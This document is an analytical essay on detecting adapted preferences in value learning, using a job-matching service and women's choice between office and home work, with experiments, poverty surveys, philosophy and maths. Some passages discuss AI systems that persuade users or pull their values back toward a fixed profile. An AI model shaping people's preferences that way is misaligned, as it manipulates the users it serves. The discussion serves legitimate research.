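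That pattern could mean that people come to like whatever they are given, or that only the couples with a working wife had learned something, because most couples had already seen the husband work. The couples with no job could have helped decide between these explanations. If they had answered like the couples with a working husband, the novelty of a working wife would be the better explanation. If their answers had fallen between those of the two groups, both groups would probably have moved towards what they had been given.

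The 15-month gap is evidence against one version of the second account, in which the women's new preference was only an adaptation to working. When the job ended, the women went back to very little paid work for more than a year, so the preference should have faded. Either it did not fade, or it had been even stronger at the end of the six weeks, when nobody measured it in this way. The gap serves as the return stage that Elster's remarks call for, although memories of a good job might also last for 15 months.

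### Measurements that would separate them

The job service could add several groups and measurements to its experiment. The table shows what each explanation predicts about a woman who prefers the office after her trial.

| What the company adds | Corrected belief | Old adaptation lifting | New adaptation to the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group that gets the facts but no trial | More choose the office | Little change | Little change |
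| Weekly ratings of the work during the trial | Better than she expected from the start | Low at first, then rising | Low at first, then rising |
| Six months back at home, with the office still open to her | Preference stays | Preference mostly stays | Preference fades |
| Trials of office work and shop work, in both orders | Same ranking in either order | Same ranking in either order | Favours the job she did last |

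The facts-only group will miss anything a woman can't learn from a leaflet. Hsu and colleagues argue that only exposure can correct beliefs about the practical consequences of a wife's work. The company could test this by telling some husbands that men in the Bangladesh study did no more housework when their wives had jobs. If those husbands changed their choices as much as husbands whose wives had worked, the facts would have been enough.

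The weekly ratings help with what the woman can learn only from experience. Before the trial, she predicts how much she will enjoy the office on a scale from 0 to 10. If she predicts 3 and reports 7 in the first week, she was probably wrong about the work. If she reports 3 in the first week and 7 after five months, her taste has probably changed. She might also have become better at the job or made friends there, so the company should ask about both.

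In the return stage, the company should keep the office job open to her. If that job disappears, the original obstacle returns, and her old preference might return with it. The company could instead send her home for six months with a guaranteed place in the office afterwards, and then ask which job she wants. The Bangladesh researchers could not promise the women their jobs back, so it is more impressive that the women's preference persisted.

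Having people try two new jobs in different orders gives the clearest evidence about new adaptation. Half of the women work in an office and then in a shop, and the other half do the reverse. By the end, both groups know both jobs, so if each group prefers the job it did last, missing information can't explain the difference. People also remember recent events better, so the company should wait a few months before asking which job they prefer.

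A smaller version needs only two nearly identical offices. The company assigns each woman to one by lot and later asks which she would choose. If familiarity had no effect, half would choose their own. Suppose 60 per cent do, while the trial as a whole has raised the share choosing office work over home work from 20 to 50 per cent. Under the softmax rule, the first shift is ln(60/40), or 0.41, and the second is ln(50/50) − ln(20/80), or 1.39. Familiarity with a particular office would then account for about 30 per cent of the change. Adaptation to office life in general would not show up in this comparison, because both groups experience office life.

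The company also needs to separate the effect of working from the effect of receiving an offer. After women had accepted a less flexible job, Ho and colleagues unexpectedly gave a random half of them the most flexible one, which let them compare women who had made the same choice but then worked in different ways. The job service could adapt this method by waiting until women accept an office trial, then drawing lots again to decide which half starts now and which half starts in a year. Before the second half starts, all of the women would have had the offer and talked it over at home, but only half would have worked in the office.

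Further groups can test particular reasons for refusing. G2LM|LIC's *Work from Home vs. Workshop* (2025), a policy brief on women's jobs in South Asia, describes an experiment that used posters to vary how visible women's work was to others. The posters had no detectable effect. A company that suspects women are refusing office work for fear of gossip could add a similar group before building that explanation into its learner.

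Each extra group costs money and leaves fewer women in the others. If the company can afford only one addition to the basic experiment, the return stage is probably the best choice, because it uses the same women and needs no second job. A corrected belief and a lifted adaptation would still be hard to tell apart, but either is a reason not to treat a woman's original refusal as settled.

### When the trial changes nothing

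Suppose the share choosing the office is 20 per cent both before and after the trial. The company might conclude that the women's preference for working from home is settled, but it should first check how many of them took part in the trial.

If six months in the office raises the share from 20 to 45 per cent among women who go, the earlier figure of about 50 women in each group is enough only if every winner goes. If half of the winners go, the share among all winners rises to 32.5 per cent, and the company needs about 190 women in each group. If 15 per cent go, as in the West Bengal office arm, the rise is less than 4 points and the company needs about 1,900 in each group. A company that expected full attendance and recruited only 50 in each group would probably detect no effect, even though the office had changed the minds of a quarter of the women who went.

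Reporting a range is therefore more useful than reporting "no effect". Suppose 20 per cent of 200 women in the control group choose the office afterwards, and 22 per cent of 200 winners do. The difference is 2 points, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 10. If only half of the winners went, the trial could have raised the share among those who went by as much as 20 points. The company can rule out a large change from a trial of this length, but a moderate change is still possible.

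An average change of zero can also hide changes in opposite directions. Ten women in 100 may have discovered that they like the office, while ten who had looked forward to it found that they hate it. The company would see this only if it had recorded each woman's choice before the trial, which the Bangladesh study did not do. A bad office can also produce a null result, even if the women would want a better one.

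A null result is good evidence of a settled preference when most of the women took the job, the job was decent, their families didn't stand in the way and the trial lasted long enough for tastes to change. Even then, it describes the group and not necessarily each woman in it. In Bangladesh, about 16 per cent of the women who had worked still wanted their husbands to have the week's job, and about 30 per cent would have given their husbands the six-month job. These women had tried paid work and had more than a year to think about it, so their answers are better evidence about what they want than those of women who had never worked. But six weeks is a short trial, and some of them may still have been deferring to their husbands.

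## Asking people, or simulations of them, about alternatives

The job service usually has no office job to give, so it can't run a trial. It can still ask the woman, or a computer model of her, what she would want if she had the option. Both are easy, but what people say they would do is a weak guide to what they actually do, as the job offers in West Bengal showed. The woman's answer also depends on the same preferences that the service is trying to check.

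### "Can't afford it" and "don't want it"

Poverty researchers have used a question of this kind since the 1980s. Kelly (2014) recounts in *Subjective Well-being and the Measurement of Poverty* that Mack and Lansley wanted to separate hardship from choice in their Breadline Britain surveys. When people lacked something that most of the public considered necessary, the researchers counted them as deprived of it only if they wanted it and couldn't afford it. Anyone deprived of three necessities counted as poor. The European Union later adopted a similar measure, whose nine items include a car, a week's holiday and a warm home.

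Suppose two women with the same low income both go without holidays. One lost her job last spring and says she can't afford to go away. The other has been poor for twenty years and says holidays don't interest her. Deprivation statistics count only the first woman as deprived. If long poverty makes people stop wanting things, these statistics will tend to miss those who have been poor the longest. One test is whether, among people who have the same income and lack the same number of things, those who have been poor longer say "don't want" more often.

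A higher rate of "don't want" answers among poor people isn't enough to show that their preferences are adapted, because they may differ from richer people in other ways. Kelly describes McKay's reanalysis of British surveys, which found that older people were more likely than younger ones to say they didn't want an item, and that income differences didn't fully explain this. Older people may have adapted to earlier hardship, but some of them may have no use for the item.

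McKay also found that nearly everyone who said they couldn't afford some necessity owned at least one thing the public considered unnecessary. "Can't afford" may therefore mean that a person chose to spend the money on something else. McKay suggested that researchers might do better to count what people lack and ignore the reasons. Hick later tested both kinds of index on another British survey and found that the one using people's reasons was more reliable and more valid.

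### Two studies that followed people over time

Crettaz and Suter (2013), in *The Impact of Adaptive Preferences on Subjective Indicators*, looked for adaptation in a Swiss panel survey, in which researchers interview the same people repeatedly. For about 1,300 people, they counted the years between 2006 and 2010 in which household income was below 60 per cent of the median. They compared people's answers in 2010, holding constant their income that year, education, employment, age, sex and household size.

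| Answer in 2010 | Change per extra year in poverty | Change after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being unable to afford three or more items, given the number missing | −12.8% | −50% |
| Odds of lacking more items, for any reason | −0.6% | −3% |
| Odds of more difficulty in making ends meet | −10% | −41% |
| Income thought necessary to get by | −5.4% | −24% |
| Odds of more satisfaction with household income | +9.3% | +56% |

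The effect in the top row means that if someone with no recent poverty has an even chance of reporting that she can't afford three or more items, a similar person who lacks just as many things but was poor for all five years has about a one-in-three chance. How long people had been poor hardly affected the number of things they lacked, but it did affect the reasons they gave, as we would expect if they had adapted to poverty.

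Crettaz and Suter found no such pattern in an index devised by Halleröd, which gives more weight to unaffordable items that more of the public considers necessary. They suggest that people find it harder to get used to lacking something that nearly everyone thinks they need. If so, women would find it easy to stop wanting office work in a place where few women do it. Crettaz and Suter also cite Halleröd's 2006 analysis of Swedish data as evidence that adaptation still affects these surveys, even though researchers have refined the questions.

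The Swiss results are less secure than they look. Crettaz and Suter followed people's incomes for five years but used their answers from only the last year, so they never observed anyone's answer change. Someone who wants few possessions may stay poor because she is content with a low-paid job, in which case her tastes caused the poverty. Crettaz and Suter also report the 0.6 per cent change as statistically significant, which is implausible with 1,300 people. Their tests probably counted the survey weights as extra respondents, and if so, the true margins of error are wider than reported. The sample also included only about two dozen people who had been poor in all five years.

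Burchardt (2004), in *One man's rags are another man's riches*, used ten years of British panel data, in which the same people were asked repeatedly how they felt about their finances. She compared people who had the same income but different income histories. Some of her calculations also allowed for differences in how people used the scale, since one person's "satisfied" may be another's "very satisfied".

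People whose income had fallen over several years were less satisfied than people whose income had stayed the same, and people whose income had risen were no more satisfied than those with a steady income. Burchardt concludes that people adapt to rising incomes, but less to falling ones. Her year-on-year results don't fit this as well, because people whose income had just risen were also less satisfied than those whose income was steady.

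If people adapt little to a fall, some of the long-term poor in Switzerland may never have wanted the things they lacked, rather than having given up wanting them. A value learner should account for both cases, since poverty may have shaped the preference in either. But a test for a change of mind, such as Elster's formal condition, can detect only people who once wanted something else.

Following the same people over time removes fixed differences between them, but not the effects of events such as illness or divorce, which can change both income and satisfaction. Burchardt allowed for disability and family size, but no survey records everything. The meaning of an answer can also change, so that after ten years on a low income, "satisfied" may mean "no worse than usual".

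Researchers could get closer to an option-set test by using a panel to follow people who said they didn't want a car while they were poor and whose incomes later rose. Suppose 30 per cent of these people then bought a car within two years, compared with 10 per cent of people who had given the same answer but had never been poor. The gap would suggest that poverty had shaped many of the original answers, although some people might have needed a car for the new job that raised their income.

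### One-step hypotheticals

A survey records people's answers to questions they were actually asked. Stuart Armstrong has proposed that a value learner also estimate what a person would think if asked about things she rarely considers. *One-step hypothetical preferences* defines a hypothetical as a short event, such as an email or a question from a friend, that makes a person picture a situation and judge it. The person needn't say anything aloud.

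The picture is a mental model $M$, and the judgement is a function $J$ that compares two possibilities within it. If someone asks the woman about an office job that ends at four, she might imagine a working day and think the office worse than home, so that $J(\text{office}, \text{home}) = -1$. Reversing the order reverses the sign. The learner's task is to estimate the map

$$f : H_t^T \to \mathcal{MJ}$$

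where $H_t^T$ is the set of short events that could reach her between time $t$ and time $t + T$, for instance within a week, and $\mathcal{MJ}$ is the set of pairs of a mental model and a judgement. Each event has to be the first of its kind in that period, so nobody could observe the whole map. Once someone has asked her about the office, it is too late to find out how she would have reacted to a different first question.

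The events are short so that the learner reports the woman's values and has little chance to change them. Philosophers who define a person's good as what she would want with full information have to imagine someone very different from her. A one-step hypothetical needs only the woman as she is, thinking about something new for a few minutes.

Because of this caution, the method can't tell an adapted preference from a settled one. A question that takes a few minutes to answer leaves an adapted preference in place, just as an offer without a trial period does.

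People will also contradict themselves. *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a person whose answers about how much they would pay for a small violin vary widely, averaging about 5.5. The answers differ between morning, midday and evening, and they change when the questioner mentions that the violin is handmade. A learner could take the plain average, give the evening answers extra weight because there are fewer of them, or work out which time of day best represents the person. Armstrong would have the learner consult the person's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about which of their preferences should count.

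The choice can decide the result for the job service. Suppose it could predict eight answers from the woman, six with her husband in the room and two when she is alone. She gives the office a 10 per cent chance in each of the six and 40 per cent in each of the two. The plain average is 17.5 per cent. Weighting the two settings equally makes it 25 per cent, and counting only her private answers makes it 40 per cent. Asking her which setting should count may not help, since her answer to that question may also depend on who is listening.

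Armstrong expects a learner to get one or two answers before the questions change the person's attitude and taint the rest. It would then have to fill the gaps with patterns from her other answers, such as a tendency to value everything more in the evening. A commenter on the post asks whether the first answers are the tainted ones, since people's opinions usually improve as they think. The commenter may well be right about a woman who has never considered office work, because her first answer may be the one she learned to give, and she may not think about the question until a later one. The service should keep both answers and note how much discussion came between them.

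Another objection, from a reader of *One-step hypothetical preferences*, is that someone might answer a strange question at random, such as whether Neanderthals should have rights, and later invent reasons to stay consistent. The reply is that the hypotheticals partly reveal a preference and partly force a choice, and that later rationalisation doesn't matter because nobody actually asks most of the questions. That works as long as the learner only predicts the answers. If a service actually asks a woman the question, she may rationalise her answer afterwards, and the service has to deal with the beliefs she forms.

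### Choosing which question to ask

If the service can ask only one or two questions, it should pick those that will teach it the most. Researchers call this *active preference learning*. A common rule is to choose the question $Q$ whose answer $q$ is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the person's wants $w$ by the largest amount:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q \big[ H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q\, H(w \mid q, Q) \big]$$

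Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

Suppose working away from home either makes no difference to the woman or lowers her utility by 2.4, and the service assigns each possibility a probability of one half. If it asks her to choose between two imaginary jobs that differ only in location, she would pick the one away from home 50 per cent of the time in the first case and 8 per cent in the second, so her answer would provide about 0.16 bits of information. If the job away from home also pays 30 per cent more, she would pick it 77 per cent of the time in the first case and 23 per cent in the second, and her answer would provide 0.22 bits. If it pays ten times more, she would accept it in either case, so the service would learn almost nothing.

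*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this rule to find out what people overlooked when they taught a robot. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot might wrongly conclude that distance from people doesn't matter. Merker and colleagues keep what the robot learned about the laptop, discard what it concluded about the person, and set the importance of things such as a nearby apple close to zero. The rule then selects questions about distance from people. The robot also tells the user what it is unsure about and asks them to focus on that.

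In simulations, this approach did 13 per cent better than the standard method after five questions. The researchers also tested it with 12 people, each of whom answered questions with and without the two changes, better starting assumptions and explanations. Each change helped the robot learn more accurately, and they helped most in combination. But the researchers had told the participants what the robot's goals should be, so the study shows how well people can pass on goals they already know. It didn't test people who lack such goals, such as a woman thinking about office work for the first time.

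The job service could likewise discard conclusions that the data don't support. Since the woman's past jobs were all at home, her record gives no reason to think that the place of work is unimportant to her. Telling her what to focus on is riskier. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named. In some simulations, the explanations made the robot worse as the questions went on, because it learned nothing more about how to balance that feature against the others. If the service asks the woman to think only about the place of work, she may give an answer that she would drop once she considered the pay.

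Any question about which job a woman would take today gives 0 bits of information about whether her preference is adapted or settled, because women with either kind of preference give the same answers. Questions about the past can be more informative. Suppose half of the women with adapted preferences remember wanting an office job as girls, compared with 10 per cent of those with settled ones. If both kinds are equally common, asking about this would give about 0.15 bits. Memories are unreliable, and many women with adapted preferences will never have wanted an office job, but even weak evidence is useful. A service that used the formula would ask this question only if its engineers had designed it to learn the origin of a preference.

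### Simulated respondents

A company could avoid tainted answers by questioning a simulation of the woman instead. It would give a language model a description of her and her past choices, then ask what she would do if an office job were open to her, using a fresh copy of the model for each question. It could then estimate thousands of points on Armstrong's map without questioning her. The estimates are good only if the model correctly predicts how she would react to a new option.

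Evidence suggests that language models are easily distracted when they stand in for human raters. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four models choose between pairs of chatbot replies. The researchers then rewrote the losing reply to be wordier or to sound more confident or more flattering, and asked again. The models switched to the rewritten reply in about 35 per cent of cases. When the models instead scored each reply separately from 1 to 7, their preference switched in only 9 per cent of cases. These models date from 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the exact rates may be out of date.

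The list of options matters too. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* made almost 300,000 calls to a commercial model that sorts texts into categories, such as the reason a customer has contacted a bank. The researchers started with the right category and the most plausible wrong one, then added others. Adding a single option typically shifted the log odds between the original two by 0.2 to 0.5, and a list of 255 options shifted them by about 1. If a simulated woman responded the same way, a shift of 1 could raise her chance of choosing the office over home work from 20 to 40 per cent.

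The size of the shift also depended on the order of the options. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong category moved the odds towards the right one by 0.57 if the paraphrase came first in the list and by 0.36 if it came last. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each category almost eliminated the shifts, but the model then chose the right category 8.7 percentage points less often.

Both studies found that models give steadier answers when they consider one option at a time, partly, perhaps, because they ignore real differences between the options. Tripathi and colleagues tested pairs of replies that followed their instructions equally well. Scoring the replies separately correctly produced a tie in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, while comparing them directly did so in only 2 to 7 per cent. A company that scored jobs separately might see a tie between two jobs that the woman would find quite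 different.

Neither study asked a model to imitate a particular person, and a good imitation shouldn't be perfectly consistent. People also violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so a simulation of the woman should change its choice when she would, and by about as much. The service can check this only by comparing the simulation with real choices.

Experiments like the Saudi one would be a good way to check a model's simulations of people. A company could describe each woman to the model as she was before she chose, with and without the fact about men's support for women's work, and see whether the model predicts the 15-point rise in women choosing the mall job. The company should use an unpublished experiment, because the model's training data may include the Saudi results. It should also check whether the model predicts which women choose the mall job, because a model could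 get both percentages right and still be wrong about most individuals.

Passing this check would show that the model can predict the effect of information. It would provide little evidence about adapted preferences, because a perfect simulation of a woman who has stopped wanting office work would also refuse office work. To predict what she would want after a year in an office, the model would have to predict how her tastes would change. The company could check such predictions only against trials that measured women's preferences before and after they worked in an office.

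### When the question creates the preference

A real woman's preferences may change as she answers. *Constructive Alignment* reviews decades of research in which people's preferences depended on how they were asked. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If the job service asks "Would you like to earn more in a friendly office?", it may create the interest it then records.

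The paper represents this with a model in which the person is part of what the AI system affects. At each step $t$, there is a state of the world $x_t$, the person's preferences $\theta_t$ and her beliefs $b_t$. The system takes an action $a_t$ within an interaction design $m_t$, which covers how it frames options and asks questions. Together these determine the probabilities of the next state:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

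In most value learning, $\theta$ is a fixed quantity that the learner tries to discover. Here, asking a question can change it.

The idea builds on work by Carroll and colleagues, whose model also lets an AI system's actions change the reward function people use to judge the results. In describing that work, Constructive Alignment stresses that existing methods already favour a person's preferences at particular times, usually implicitly. Learning from demonstrations favours her early preferences, training on ratings favours those she has after the interaction, and recommender systems favour what engages her at the moment.

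The utilities from the earlier examples show why the timing matters. Suppose the service can either leave the woman in her home job or persuade her over several weeks that she wants to work in the office and then place her there.

| What the service does | Value by her original tastes | Value by her later tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her in home work | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Persuades her and places her in an office | 0 | 2.4 |

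A service would persuade her if engineers judged it by how satisfied users end up, but would leave her alone if they judged it by her original tastes. Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule that lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person might have. This rule forbids persuading her, because persuasion lowers her utility from 1.39 to 0 by her original tastes. But the numbers would be the same if her original tastes were adapted and some months in the office undid the adaptation. The rule would then forbid the trial that could help her. *Constructive Alignment* raises a related objection, that such a rule would often recommend doing nothing.

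A learner can also hold a preference in place. In Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, each person has an AI assistant with a picture $M$ of the person's values $V$. Experience moves $V$ towards whatever suits the person's surroundings, while the assistant pulls it back towards $M$ with strength $\alpha$. The pull is

$$\Delta V = \alpha (M - V)$$

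Suppose the woman works in an office, and experience closes 11 per cent of the gap between her present value for office work and 2.4 each month, which is about half the gap in six months. Her assistant still has her down as valuing office work at 0, never updates this, and closes 30 per cent of the gap in the other direction each month by the jobs it shows her and the way it describes them. Her value for office work then settles where the two pulls balance, at

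$$\frac{0.11 \times 2.4}{0.11 + 0.30} \approx 0.64$$

With the assistant, she would choose the office over working from home 32 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent without it. If the assistant kept updating its picture, $M$ would follow $V$ upwards and she would still reach 2.4, but more slowly. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an assistant tied to a fixed picture can lock people into old values. They assume the strength of the pull in their model rather than measuring it, but they cite a randomised experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy.

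### Safeguards

*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how an AI system may change a person, whatever else the system is trying to achieve. One limits conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another, *reflective endorsement*, limits how strongly she would object to what happened, given the preferences she ends up with.

Both could stop a service from pushing a woman into a life she would regret, but they work badly for adapted preferences. A woman who has stopped wanting what she can't have may feel little inner conflict, and telling her about a good office job could create some. Judging by her final preferences doesn't help either if the service shaped them, since a woman it had persuaded to love the office would approve of the persuasion. The service therefore also needs safeguards that don't depend on her approval.

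One safeguard is to separate the people who write the questions from those who earn money when a woman takes a job. The question writers should settle the wording and the list of alternatives before any answers come in, and include "neither" and "I don't know" as possible answers. The service should also ask women in offices about work at home, as well as asking women at home about office work. If it questions only one group's preference, it will tend to unsettle only that group.

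The service can randomly vary the wording and the order of the options and report how much the answers change. If 18 per cent of women say they would take the office job under one wording and 35 per cent under another, it should store the range, because an average would hide the effect of the wording. Recording the exact wording with each answer also lets someone correct the record later if a question turns out to have been misleading. Answers should carry a date and count for less as they age, so that the service doesn't keep treating a woman according to what she wanted three years ago.

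The service can measure its own influence by leaving a random group of women unquestioned and comparing what both groups do later. Suppose that over the next six months, 20 per cent of the unquestioned women apply for office jobs, compared with 26 per cent of those who answered the questions. The questions would have led about 6 more women in 100 to apply, whether by informing, reminding or persuading them. Detecting this difference takes about 770 women in each group, which is a lot for a field experiment but few for a service with a million users.

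## Deciding what to do with the result

Suppose the job-matching service has tested 1,000 women who say they prefer home work, and has flagged some of those preferences as adapted. Before it acts on a flag, the company needs to know how often its flags are wrong. For illustration, say 20 per cent of the preferences really are adapted, and the test flags 80 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest.

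The test then flags 160 of the 200 women with adapted preferences and 240 of the other 800. Only 160 of the 400 flagged preferences, or 40 per cent, are adapted. If $b$ is the share of preferences that are adapted (the base rate), $s$ the share of those that the test catches, and $f$ the share of the rest that it flags by mistake, then

$$P(\text{adapted} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f}$$

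The answer depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | Adapted, among flagged preferences | Adapted, among unflagged preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 1% |
| 20% | 40% | 7% |
| 50% | 73% | 22% |
| 80% | 91% | 53% |

If 20 per cent of preferences are adapted, a test that caught all of them would raise the share of flagged preferences that are adapted only from 40 per cent to 45. Cutting the share of non-adapted preferences that the test flags by mistake from 30 per cent to 10 would raise it to 67, so the company should work on reducing mistaken flags first.

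To estimate these rates, the company could run its cheap test on a few hundred women and then give them all a long trial of office work. The estimates would cover only women willing to take part, and a trial can create a new adaptation. Without a trial, the company would have to guess the base rate, and its guess may reflect prejudice.

The philosopher Jessica Begon reports in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that disabled people rate their own welfare about as highly as other people do, and sometimes higher. Many non-disabled people find this hard to believe and suspect adaptation. With the error rates above, an observer who starts from a base rate of 80 per cent will take nine flags in ten to be correct, while one who starts from 5 per cent will take one in eight to be correct, although both have heard the same testimony. Begon warns that unjustified mistrust of a group that already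 gets little hearing may be a serious injustice in itself. But she doesn't want to drop the idea of adapted preferences, because then nobody would notice mistreatment that its victims have stopped complaining about.

### Does adaptation count against a preference?

Suppose the flag is right, and the woman prefers home work because no office would hire her. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many such preferences are rational. By his test, which Breakey quotes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, an adapted preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. The preference need not have formed autonomously, as long as she could keep it autonomously.

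Breakey supports this with the case of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult, free of her parents, she loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, however she came to love tennis.

Breakey also thinks that giving up a hopeless want is often wise. Wanting what we can't get brings disappointment and anxiety, and chasing it wastes time. Most people care about being happy, so most would endorse a preference they had adapted for this reason. The exception is someone who adapted by mistake. If the woman gave up on offices because she wrongly thought none would hire her, she might not endorse her adapted preference once she learned that some would.

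The argument is weaker once an office job is open to her. Being unable to get one was a good reason not to want one, and a real offer removes that reason. So if the company asked for her appraisal before the offer, it should ask again afterwards.

Colburn would still discount the preference if its explanation has to stay hidden from her. Bruckner replies in *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011) that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences formed this way. Either way, the company can tell her what it suspects and ask her to appraise the preference again.

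Begon raises a harder case, a woman who has absorbed a complete set of sexist norms. If she believes that women belong at home, she can learn why she prefers domestic work and still endorse that preference. Begon answers that a preference's reliability depends on what it is used for. The woman's preference may be a good guide to what suits her now but not to what society owes her. Similarly, a disabled student may sensibly avoid universities that exclude disabled people, but that choice doesn't show that the universities treat disabled people fairly. The same student might say, if asked, that an accessible university would be better, so the company should also record whether a preference comes from a choice, a report of satisfaction or an answer to a hypothetical question.

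Breakey similarly distinguishes consent from the distribution of opportunities. The woman's preference is a good reason not to push her into an office job but a poor reason to open fewer offices in her district, because a preference that made sense in her circumstances need not suit anyone else. A value learner should therefore not take her refusals as a reason to hide office jobs from her neighbour, or later from her daughter.

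### Is adaptation the wrong thing to look for?

Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the usual examples of adapted preferences are bad, it can't be because they are adaptive. The paper takes no position on whether they are bad. Suppose two women do the same home work, which leaves both poor and isolated. One adapted to it and the other always wanted it. If the poverty and isolation are bad for the first woman, they seem just as bad for the second. And if the work suits both women, the first woman's history seems no reason to trouble her. On this view, the company should look directly at pay, isolation and false beliefs.

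Eftekhari (2021) replies in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* that some adapted preferences involve a mistake in reasoning. A driver with a long commute might rank fuel efficiency above a handsome interior for that reason. If the efficient car becomes unavailable, the driver may sensibly buy the one with the handsome interior. But the commute hasn't changed, so the driver has no new reason to think that efficiency matters less. Similarly, a woman who cared about pay because she supports a child may stop applying to offices when they won't hire her. She makes the same mistake if she also decides that pay no longer matters much, although she still supports the child.

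It would therefore help the company to ask her what changed, apart from the office being closed to her. She might say that her child has left home, or that she has come to enjoy working alone, and either would be a proper reason. Dorsey could accept this and say that the fault then lies in the bad reasoning, since people also reason badly when every option is available. That seems right, but adaptation is still a clue to where such mistakes are likely.

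Adaptation also matters to a value learner because it affects how well a preference serves as evidence of a person's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as proxies for values but should not be the target. If the woman's preference for home work depends on the options she had, it is weaker evidence of what she would value in other circumstances. The flag can therefore lower the learner's confidence in a prediction without implying that anything is wrong with her or her preference. Dorsey's argument concerns what makes a preference bad, so it doesn't count against this use.

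### Better now, but worse in prospect

A preference can also be good for a person at one time of life and bad at another. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) considers experiences that change what a person cares about. Afterwards, the life she has adapted to can be better for her than the alternative would now be, though her earlier self might have done better to change in a different way. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on all the most widely defended theories of well-being.

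Suppose that at 18 the woman could have adapted to either kind of work. Office work would have become worth 2.4 to her and home work 1.39, so office work was the better prospect. At 40, after two decades at home, home work is worth 1.39 to her and office work 0, so home work is now better. A service that advises her at 40 and a government that plans jobs for 18-year-olds could therefore reach opposite conclusions about office work and both be right.

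At 40, the answer also depends on whether her tastes can change again. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each six months in the office closes half the remaining gap to 2.4, and treat the utilities as amounts per month. Office work would overtake home work after about seven and a half months, and she would have made up her early losses after about a year and a half. A move could therefore be well worth it if she had 20 years of work ahead of her, but not if she planned to stop in a year. If her tastes no longer change, she would never make up the loss.

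### Being glad afterwards

If the woman moves to the office and is glad a year later, her gladness may not prove that the move was right, though the company will want to count it as proof. Harman (2009) shows why in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. Inferring from her later gladness that the move was right seems to depend on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be no worse informed and no worse at judging, you should have that preference now.

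In Harman's counterexample, a 14-year-old is considering having a child. She knows that if she does, she will love the child and be glad she had it. Her later gladness will be reasonable and won't rest on a false belief, but she should still wait. The later preference is reasonable because she will then love a particular child, who doesn't exist when she is deciding at 14.

One objection is that the girl would be glad whichever she chose, so the two predictions cancel out. Harman answers that either choice would then be reasonable, but having a child at 14 is not. In another of her cases, someone who likes questioning authority considers joining the army reserves, knowing that army life would teach them to value toughness and respect for rank. Harman denies that the approval they would feel afterwards is a good reason to join.

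The army case is closest to the office trial, because months in an office may also change what the woman values. If they do, her gladness shows that she fits her new life, but she might have fitted the old one too. Another woman's gladness that she stayed at home is the same kind of evidence, so the company can't dismiss it and still rely on the office worker's.

Harman still accepts that gladness usually indicates a good choice. Someone who skips a film to finish a paper will probably be glad the next day because finishing the paper was in fact better. Gladness is weaker evidence when it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The company can check for these problems by asking the woman what she is glad about. If she mentions the pay and the shorter hours, which she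 also cared about before the move, her answer is fairly good evidence. If she mainly says she can't imagine life without her friends at the office, she might have said the same of any workplace.

A stricter check compares people who took each path. Harman considers a rule that a person should do something if she would be glad to have done it and regret not having done it. None of her main cases count against this rule, though she leaves open whether it has exceptions. The refugee-camp experiment allows a rough version of this check. Most women wanted the one-week job for themselves, whether they or their husbands had done the original job. A majority wanted the six-month job for themselves only among the women who had worked. The trial therefore seems less likely to have produced the preference for the short job than the preference for the long one. However, these answers concern the next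 job, not whether people were glad of the last one.

### What the learner can do

The flagged woman's preference has a 40 per cent chance of being adapted. If we assume that it is otherwise settled, and ignore for now the months it takes to get used to an office, an office job is worth 2.4 to her if her preference is adapted and 0 if it is settled, an average of 0.96. Home work is worth 1.39 either way. Moving every flagged woman into an office would therefore do harm on average, and it would also take the decision away from her. The average effect would become positive if the base rate were above about 34 per cent, but a company that earns a fee for each office placement should not be the one to estimate that rate.

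Five milder responses remain. The table gives the cost of each in units of utility where possible.

| Response | Cost if her preference is settled | Cost if it is adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the preference as recorded | None | 1.01 a month for as long as she goes without office work |
| Give it less weight | None while home jobs stay at the top of her list, and up to 1.39 a month if the new ranking leads her into an office | 1.01 a month while home jobs stay at the top |
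| Stay uncertain | Some listings she doesn't want | 1.01 a month until the service learns more |
| Ask again | Her time, and a risk of talking her out of work that suits her | A delay, and a second refusal that looks like confirmation |
| Widen her real options | The expense of a place in the office, and 1.39 for each month of a trial she dislikes | 1.01 a month until she tries the office |

*Keeping the preference* is the right response for 60 per cent of the flagged women, but for the other 40 per cent it can let the loss continue for decades.

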